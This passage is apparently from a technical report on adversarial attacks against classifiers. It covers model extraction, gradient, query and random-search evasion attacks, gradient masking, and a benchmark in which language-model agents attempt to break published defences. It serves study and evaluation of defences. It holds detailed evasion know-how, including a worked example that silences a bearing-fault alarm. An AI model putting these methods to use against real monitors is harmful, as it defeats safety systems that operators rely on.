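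They also prove that these relations can't be reversed. To show that labels don't determine scores, they imagine two models that differ only in their scores at a single input. Ordinary neural networks can't differ this way because their scores change continuously, but doubling all of a model's scores proves the same point without changing any label. To show that scores don't determine parameters, they argue that infinitely many parameter settings can fit any finite set of queries to a nonlinear model. An attacker therefore can't, in general, be certain of the exact parameters, though they acknowledge that a close approximation may still be possible.

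Attackers can only be partially ordered by what they know, because their knowledge of the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence is ordered separately. For example, an attacker who has the training data but can't query the model ranks neither above nor below one who can query it but has no data.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum define a game for comparing attacks. The defender trains a model, and the attacker uses the available oracles to produce an altered input. Before submitting it, the attacker can check it against a distinguisher, a test for telling altered inputs from ordinary ones. The defender then applies the real distinguisher, which may differ from the one the attacker used. If it flags the input, the attacker loses. Otherwise the model classifies the input, and the attacker wins if the classification meets the attack's goal.

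One review gathered 83 papers on image classifiers, selected 20, and compared published results from the comparable ones. On undefended models for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the best white-box attack caused errors on 99.96% of images and the best transfer attack on 92.62%. The review concludes that transfer attacks "might not be as difficult as previously thought". That conclusion depends on what the attacker has. The successful transfer attackers had the training data and details of the training procedure, while one with only unrelated data reached 47.19%, though against a different model.

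The comparisons are rough because the papers used different models and budgets. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the five published rates for a transfer attack average 42.5% (the survey gives 47.52%, which doesn't match its own figures), compared with 42.1% for the best white-box attack. On the same models, the best white-box attacker could also run the transfer attack, so the transfer attack's slightly higher average must come from the choice of models or from weaknesses in the particular white-box attack.

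### From queries to a copy of the model

Model extraction, which recovers a model through queries, can turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one, as in the three-score example.

For a linear classifier, labels are enough to estimate the relative sizes of the weights. Lowd and Meek start with one input from each class and change the first into the second, one feature at a time. When the label flips, the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight. They set the size of that weight to 1, since only the ratios between weights matter, and adjust the feature until the input is almost on the boundary. They then move the input one unit away from the boundary along the same feature and measure how far each other feature must move to bring it back. A feature that has to move four units has a quarter of the weight.

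Lowd and Meek prove that the number of queries grows at most polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If every feature has a fixed penalty per unit of change, the evasion with the smallest total penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty.

The problem is harder when features can only be present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a feature can affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. The attacker can still find a way to evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends this approach to a broader family of classifiers. It shows how to evade them with nearly the smallest change possible without reconstructing the boundary, so preventing extraction does not prevent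 evasion.

Extracting a model takes far fewer queries when the attacker can see its scores. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues tested equation-solving on Amazon's prediction service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one logistic regression model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds, and both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When they used only labels on several kinds of model, their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of the input space, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

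### Extracting neural networks

Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. Such a network's output is made of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use these bends to recover the network's parameters in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020).

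For example, suppose a neuron contributes 3 × max(2x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0) to the output. Where the neuron switches on, the slope along x₁ changes by 6 and the slope along x₂ by 3 in size, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. If both inputs rise together, the slope changes by 3. It would change by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs must be opposite. The neuron's scale doesn't matter because, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains, a change in scale can be offset in the weights of the next layer.

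The attacker can't tell from the bend alone which side is active. Weights of (2, −1) and (−2, 1), with matching constants, produce the same bend in the same place. The 2020 attack may have to try the possible combinations of signs, which double in number with every neuron in a layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this obstacle. Once the attacker has recovered one layer, the same method works on the next.

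Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any input and received the raw output in 64-bit precision. In *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the 2023 result "much more theoretical than practical".

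When a model returns only labels, an attacker can see its bends only along the decision boundary, which changes direction where it crosses a neuron's switching point. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first attack of this kind and reports extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours. The parameter count is misleading because the networks in those experiments had at most four hidden neurons.

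In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) demonstrated their attack on a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They took shortcuts that a real attacker couldn't. They computed gradients directly from the model, assumed that all earlier layers were already known exactly, and skipped a sorting step that would have taken weeks.

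The polynomial bound also may not always hold. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that some neurons in trained networks are almost always active. An attacker may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth to observe one switching off, so Ito, Miura and Todo infer the missing weights from the next layer.

A year later, the same three researchers completed the first full label-only extraction of trained deep networks (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks had 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 98.4% of test inputs, though these inputs were random noise, not pictures.

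| Attack | Feedback | Model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* | Scores | Logistic regression | 650 and 1,485 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw output | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons | 3 million |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion |

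At 1,000 queries a second, 5.3 billion queries would take two months. A bearing monitor that classified one window at a time, each lasting a sixth of a second, would take about 28 years to answer them. Exact extraction from labels is therefore possible for small networks, but hardly a threat to a monitor that classifies in real time, unless the attacker can avoid this delay by running the classifier offline.

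Other limits may not last. The 2023 method works for ReLU and other piecewise linear neurons, but not for smooth ones such as sigmoids. Two papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, address the case where the attacker doesn't know the architecture. An attacker may also settle for training a surrogate on the model's outputs, which doesn't require reproducing the parameters.

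### Whether secrecy protects a model

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to systems in general. They assume that the attacker knows the design, and keep secret only something small that they can replace.

Model parameters are a poor substitute for a cryptographic key. Each answer the model gives reveals something about them, and as Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point out, neural networks, unlike ciphers, are not designed to withstand queries chosen by an attacker. Replacing the parameters is also less effective than replacing a key. A new key makes the old one useless, but a network retrained on the same data may share the old network's weaknesses, in which case a transfer attack can succeed without access to the new parameters.

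Secrecy can still help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured one case. A defender chooses between an ordinary model and a defended one, meaning one hardened against adversarial examples. A transfer attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate. In tests of nine attacks involving 181 image classifiers, attackers generally did better when their surrogate matched the defender's choice. The table gives the error rates that one attack, VNI-FGSM, caused on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

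| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to reveal which model it uses, the defended model is the better choice. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice stays secret, the defender can lower the expected error rate to 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker uses, by using the ordinary model at random 21.5% of the time. Disclosure therefore raises the expected error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

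Fenaux and colleagues found that disclosing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. These effects are small, and having a defence matters far more than hiding it. In the table, an attacker who knows the defender's choice causes about 22 points more errors on the ordinary model than on the defended one.

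Keeping a model secret protects it more when the attacker's surrogate is a poor match for it. On CIFAR-10, the best attack using an undefended surrogate raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, so they overstated the strength of these defences.

The result is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. In the game, a transparent defender must commit to one model and announce it. If the defender could announce the odds and hide only the random draw, the expected error rate would still be 36.07%, because those odds leave the attacker with no better response. The odds can therefore be public as long as the draw, which acts as the key, stays secret. The experiment concerns only whether a defence exists, so it can't show what a plant would gain by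 hiding its parameters or sensor data.

### Cost, motive and likelihood

None of these proofs realistically accounts for the expense and risk of an attack. An algorithm that needs billions of queries can count as efficient if the number grows slowly enough with the size of the network. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's oracles can limit the number of queries, but they don't account for the price of a query or the risk that someone notices it.

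The transparency game also leaves out the attacker's motives. It assumes that the attacker always attacks and gains equally from every error. A real saboteur might prefer to cut a cable, and a thief who has copied a model may want to sell it rather than fool it.

The orderings also don't show how likely each kind of attacker is to appear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a white-box attacker succeeds 95% of the time but attacks a plant once in 1,000 years, while a transfer attacker succeeds 40% of the time and attacks once in 50 years. On average, there would be about 0.001 successful white-box attacks a year and 0.008 successful transfer attacks. The less capable attacker is the larger risk unless each successful white-box attack does more than eight times as much damage.

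## Experiments with full access to the model

The standard white-box attacks differ mainly in how they use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Researchers developed them on images, but the formulas work for any list of numbers, including a window of vibration readings. Below, L(x, y) is the loss for input x and label y, and ∇L(x, y) is its gradient with respect to x.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

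The simplest of these attacks comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), gives it in two forms:

- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), where y is the true class
- targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)), where t is the attacker's chosen class

The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. An L-infinity budget lets the attack change every input value by the full ε, so it needs only the direction of each change, not the size of the gradient.

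The plus becomes a minus because the loss now uses the target label instead of the true one. The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the true class, which is low when the model is right, while the targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class, which starts high. The sign and the label have to change together, because a minus sign with the true label would make the model more confident in the right answer, and a plus sign with the target label would push the input away from the target class.

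The three-score bearing classifier illustrates the difference between untargeted and targeted steps. For the recording (1.3, 0.9), its scores correspond to probabilities of 0.41 for an inner-ring fault (the true class), 0.28 for an outer-ring fault and 0.31 for "normal". The gradient of the loss for the true class is (−0.59, 0.28), so an untargeted step with ε = 0.35 lowers x₁ and raises x₂. This moves the recording to (0.95, 1.25), which the classifier labels an outer-ring fault. The gradient of the loss for the target class "normal" is (0.41, 0.28). A targeted step subtracts the sign of this gradient, which lowers both values and moves the recording to (0.95, 0.55). The classifier labels this point "normal", so the alarm stops.

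On a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is the worst perturbation possible. It raised the error rate of one such classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A neural network trained on all ten digits of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images at the same ε.

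### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

- untargeted: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))
- targeted: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ, t)))

Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a reading starts at 0.500 with ε = 0.010 and a step moves it to 0.512, the projection sets it to 0.510.

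The loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD may stop at a low one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of very similar height. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks.

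They also used PGD as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. As a formula, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over the data of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)].

The resulting networks classified 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

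### The smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst error within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces the error. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker wants. It uses the raw scores, before the model turns them into probabilities:

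- targeted: f = max(highest score of any class except t − score of t, −κ)
- untargeted: f = max(score of y − highest score of any other class, −κ)

κ is the margin by which the wrong class should outscore the others. Carlini and Wagner used only the targeted form because an untargeted attacker can target each wrong class in turn and keep the smallest change.

The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the perturbation small. Suppose the attacker wants the recording (1.3, 0.9) classified as "normal" and lowers x₁ by d. With κ = 0, the quantity to minimise is d² + c(0.3 − d) until the recording reaches the boundary at d = 0.3. For c = 0.4 the minimum is at d = 0.2, so the attack stops before the boundary and the alarm still sounds. Any c of at least 0.6 takes the recording to the boundary, and a small positive κ takes it across. On a network, the right c isn't obvious,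 so Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of bisection on it, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searched over w, which can take any value.

Finding the smallest change that causes an error for each input gives more information than measuring the success rate at one budget. The three bearing recordings from earlier need changes of more than 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 for any error, so all three withstand a budget of 0.10, two withstand 0.17 and none withstands 0.25. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluators should report the whole curve of success rate against budget. For attacks with a fixed budget, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) finds the smallest successful budget ε for each input by bisection.

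### Targeted and untargeted attacks compared

Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image tested on undefended networks, whatever the target. The size of the change needed depended on the attacker's goal. The table gives the average L-infinity size of the change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong class | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
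| Random wrong class | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Hardest wrong class | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.01 |

Reaching the hardest target class took about twice as much change as reaching the easiest. The gap in the L2 norm was wider on ImageNet, where the change measured 0.32 to cause any error, 0.96 to reach a random class and 2.22 to reach the hardest.

These averages suggest that the goal makes little difference to success rates on undefended image classifiers at typical budgets. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is well above the average even for the hardest class. The bearing example had a large gap because its budget of 0.25 was between the sizes needed for the two goals.

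A weak attack can make the targeted goal look much harder than it is. With the best ε for each image, the fast gradient sign method made the model misclassify 100% of the ImageNet images but produced a randomly chosen target label on only 2%. Taking several smaller steps against the same model raised the targeted success rate to 99%, so the 2% reflected the limits of a single step.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, compared the goals directly at one budget. They attacked a residual network (a common type of image classifier) trained on ImageNet with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that encourages a model to give similar scores to an image and its altered version. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and up to 1,000 PGD steps, the results were:

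| Goal | Attack success | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random target | 98.6% | 0.6% |
| Any error | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The gap is only 1.3 percentage points, but the defence had failed almost completely, so a larger gap was not possible. On a model that resists many attacks, the gap could be much wider.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) claimed 27.9% accuracy for its defence under targeted attack. The defence's designers told Engstrom and colleagues that this figure came from unreleased models. On ImageNet they had tested only targeted attacks, citing advice that these are more meaningful there. That advice makes sense for someone demonstrating an attack, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman proves little, but a defender has to rule out every error and should therefore test untargeted attacks, which are easiest for the attacker.

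### Why evaluators give the attacker everything

A defence has to withstand every perturbation of an input, because an attacker needs only one that works. Evaluators can't try them all, so they look for the worst one using the best information available, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. Searching with gradients also takes little computation, since each step of PGD needs only one forward pass through the model to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient.

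Testing a model only against black-box attacks can make it look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 64% of images correctly under transfer and other black-box attacks, but only 46% under white-box attacks. On MNIST, the figures were 95% and 89%.

Carlini and Wagner call the assumption of full access "conservative and realistic", because an attacker who can query a model may be able to train and attack a substitute. The assumption is clearly conservative, but how realistic it is depends on whether the attacker can query the model or get suitable data, and on how well attacks on the substitute transfer to the original model.

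These tests usually measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, as *RobustBench* (2020) explains, because a better attack might find more errors. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, though often a very low one. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3, the two bounds are close. A certificate guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the best attacks reduce accuracy to 93.96%.

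A robust accuracy of 46% means that someone with the model's parameters and complete control of the input could cause an error on at least 54% of images. This figure holds only for the stated budget and norm, and it doesn't show how likely such an attack is or whether real attackers use gradients.

### Masked gradients

A gradient attack can fail because the gradient is useless, even though a small harmful perturbation exists. An early example was defensive distillation, which retrains a network in a way that makes its raw scores far larger. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks still succeeded on 100% of the images they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

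The bearing classifier shows how rounding made the older attacks fail. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, but the probability of the predicted class for (1.3, 0.9) rises from 0.41 to about 1 − 10⁻¹³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The gradient along x₁ is then exactly zero, while the one along x₂ is tiny but still positive. An untargeted gradient-sign step with ε = 0.35 therefore changes only x₂, moving the recording to (1.3, 1.25), where the classifier still predicts an inner-ring fault. The attack fails even though the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by using differences between raw scores.

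In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that an attacker couldn't use directly. Athalye and colleagues found three causes of such gradients and a way around each.

Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. For example, a program might round every reading to the nearest 0.05 before classifying it, so a tiny change usually has no effect. The attacker includes the rounding when computing the output but skips it when computing the gradient. This works because the rounded input is close to the original.

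Other defences change the input at random, so each gradient is correct for only one draw, and the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A third group passes the input through a long chain of calculations that makes the gradient vanish or explode. Against these, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer passes through the chain.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Under attack, five of the seven classified at most 5% of images correctly, and the other two classified 9% and 55% correctly. Where a defence also used adversarial training, the figure is for the defence without it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of two other defences that didn't mask gradients, classified 47% of images correctly under attack.

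The warning signs of a failing gradient attack follow from the rule that more knowledge, more steps or a larger perturbation budget should never weaken the best attack. If a single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one, or an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them, the gradient attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should reach 100% success, since the attacker can replace the input altogether. Evaluators can run all these checks without understanding how the defence works.

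### AutoAttack

Many evaluations also failed because researchers chose a poor step size or loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could make these mistakes. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

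Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. Each update first takes an ordinary PGD step from xₖ to a trial point z, then combines it with the previous movement:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point so far.

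One version maximises the usual loss for the true class. The other maximises a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores). If z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ ≥ z₄ are the four highest scores, its two forms are:

- untargeted: −(score of y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)
- targeted: −(score of y − score of t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

The attacker maximises both forms, so the sign in front of the loss does not change. In the formula, the score of the target t has the opposite sign to that of the true class y, so raising the loss raises t relative to y. Dividing by another difference between scores cancels any rescaling. For the recording (1.3, 0.9), the untargeted loss is −0.3/0.4 = −0.75, even if the scores are multiplied by 100. A step of 0.35 along the sign of the loss's gradient lowers both numbers in the recording and produces "normal", even on the rescaled classifier.

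The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation by repeatedly treating the decision boundary as flat. Its untargeted form uses the boundaries between the correct class y and every wrong class, while its targeted form uses only the boundary between y and the target class t. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random changes and the model's scores instead of gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are masked.

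AutoAttack uses the targeted forms of FAB and the ratio loss, with nine different targets for each input, but counts any error as success. Croce and Hein found that nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD with the ratio loss left lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Any error counted as success in both cases, so the result doesn't show that a targeted error is easier to cause. Aiming at nine classes in turn was a better way of finding any error, though the four extra runs may have helped.

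For all but one of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0% with the ratio loss. On another, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.34% despite having more information. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack found 44.04%, only three points below the published 47.04%. Their conjecture about PGD was fairly accurate for their own model but would have been unreliable for many others.

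### How robust the best models are

*RobustBench* publicly ranks defended models, using AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks these results, listed a best score of 71.1% in 2026. The page covers only three models, none newer than 2023, so the current record may well be higher.

An older copy of the leaderboard, in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, lists a 2023 model with the same score that was trained with an extra 50 million synthetic images. It classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and 71.07% under attack. Robust accuracy had risen by about 27 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' model. Although the 2023 model was trained to resist this kind of attack, an attacker who could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range would still cause an error on nearly a quarter of the images it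 otherwise classified correctly. A plant's classifier that has had no adversarial training cannot be expected to reach such a score.

### Adaptive attacks and automation

A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences published at leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence.

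Some of the same researchers later tested how far language models could do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 suitable defence papers with public code, but could get the code from only 46 of them to run.

For each defence, a language-model agent receives the source code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. The agent works in four stages, and the figures show how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 tests, got through at each:

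| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make the fast gradient sign method work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Most failures came before the attack itself. Agents struggled to convert untidy research code into a form that let them compute gradients. None broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because they kept calling functions it doesn't have. Agents also sometimes obtained a masked gradient without noticing.

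The conference version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published that July, has better results:

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Success on the tidy code in the exercises is therefore a poor predictor of success on real research code. These scores are from mid-2025, and newer models would probably do better.

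Attacks on some defences can thus be automated, contrary to the unqualified 2020 claim that they cannot, although the agents still had to tailor their attacks to each defence. Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models may have seen them in training. This probably didn't inflate the March scores much, because giving the agents the relevant attack paper hardly improved their results. In those tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Lack of expertise may soon be a smaller obstacle for attackers than getting a copy of the defended model.

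## Experiments with queries or surrogate models only

An attacker who can't compute the model's gradient can still query the model or build the attack on a surrogate. Several query experiments used the same ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, and the same L-infinity budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so their query counts are directly comparable.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

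If a model returns its scores, an attacker can measure the gradient one input value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO* (short for "zeroth order optimization"), estimated the slope of the loss L along the i-th value as

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only that value and h is a small step. On the three-score bearing classifier, take the recording (1.3, 0.9) and a step of 0.1. The loss is 0.823 at x₁ = 1.4 and 0.940 at x₁ = 1.2, which gives a slope of −0.585. The exact slope is the same to three decimals.

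Rounding the scores is a weak defence against this. ZOO used a step of 0.0001, which would change the inner-ring score by only about 0.00002, a difference that rounding to three decimals would usually erase. But with a step of 0.1, the rounded scores are 0.439 and 0.391, and the attacker still gets a slope of −0.58. A step that large would be less accurate on a network whose output bends sharply.

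The main drawback is the number of queries. Estimating each slope takes two, so a full gradient takes 4,096 for a window of 2,048 vibration readings and 536,406 for an Inception-v3 image. An attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates only 128 values per round, and on large images it searches for a coarse 32 × 32 pixel perturbation and enlarges it to full size.

With these savings, ZOO caused an error on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. Its changes to the images were about three times as large in the L2 norm as those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues also tried a targeted attack on a picture of a bagel on which their untargeted attack had failed, and got it classified as a grand piano after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

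Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the input values at once. They drew n random directions u₁, u₂, … and estimated the gradient of P, the model's score for the target class, as

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the test step. Each bracket measures whether moving along uᵢ raises or lowers the score. Directions that raise it count positively, and those that lower it count negatively, so the sum points roughly along the true gradient. A rough direction is enough for projected gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each component.

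This attack reached a randomly chosen target class on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. But its performance varies between networks. *NATTACK* (2019) attributes this to some networks' output not being smooth, which probably makes the estimates unstable.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by the full ε. Then it picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel. If a query shows that the loss has improved, it keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

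Squares work well because the first layers of most image networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. For a given number of changed pixels, a square covers the largest number of whole patches. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels instead, the attack on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, needed an average of 339 queries, up from 73. An attacker with vibration data would have to adapt the method, perhaps by changing runs of successive readings.

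For the targeted version, Andriushchenko and colleagues switched from the gap between the target's score and the highest other score to the usual loss for the target class, which depends on all the scores. With 1,000 classes, the highest other class may change from one step to the next, and they suspect that successive changes to the image then cancel each other out.

The table compares attacks on Inception-v3 at the budget of 0.05. The last two rows show versions of the random-direction attack that receive less feedback.

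| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | All scores | Any error | 99.7% | 24 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Random target | 100% | 2,859 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Random target | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top score | Random target | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Label | Random target | 90% | 2.7 million |

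The same attack took about 120 times as many queries to produce a chosen class as to produce an error of any kind. The ratio would probably be smaller for a monitor with ten classes, where a random target class is closer to the original one.

The figure of 24 is also partly due to a generous perturbation budget. Changes of 0.05 are visible. On a third network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. Suya and colleagues likewise found that the first query of the Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images. At a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, the changes were imperceptible, but the median rose to 391 queries and the attack failed on 5.4% of images.

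Random search can also expose masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 changes of up to 2 to attack the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes. The network still classified 59.8% of digits correctly under projected gradient descent with 100 random starts, but only 16.7% under the Square Attack. They also tested a defence that averages a network's output over random points near the input. The defence's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% under projected gradient descent and 0.4% under the Square Attack.

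### When the model returns only its top score

A targeted attacker who sees only the highest score can't measure progress from the original image, because the model's output for it doesn't include the target class's score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with an image of the target class and blend in the original as far as they can without losing the target label. They then use estimated gradients to raise the target's score, which allows more blending, and repeat both steps until the image is within the perturbation budget.

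Suya and colleagues found no other attack designed for top-k scores, so they built one by adapting the Square Attack in the same way. They compared the two on targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries. The new version clearly did better as the number of queries grew, with a success rate of over 30%. However, SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than the new version.

Extra feedback can't weaken the best possible attack, so the comparison shows only that researchers haven't yet learned to use the top score well. The success rates are also hard to reconcile. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 93.6%, with half of the attacks finished in under 50,000 queries, yet an improved version of their attack reaches little more than 30% in 100,000.

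### Label-only attacks

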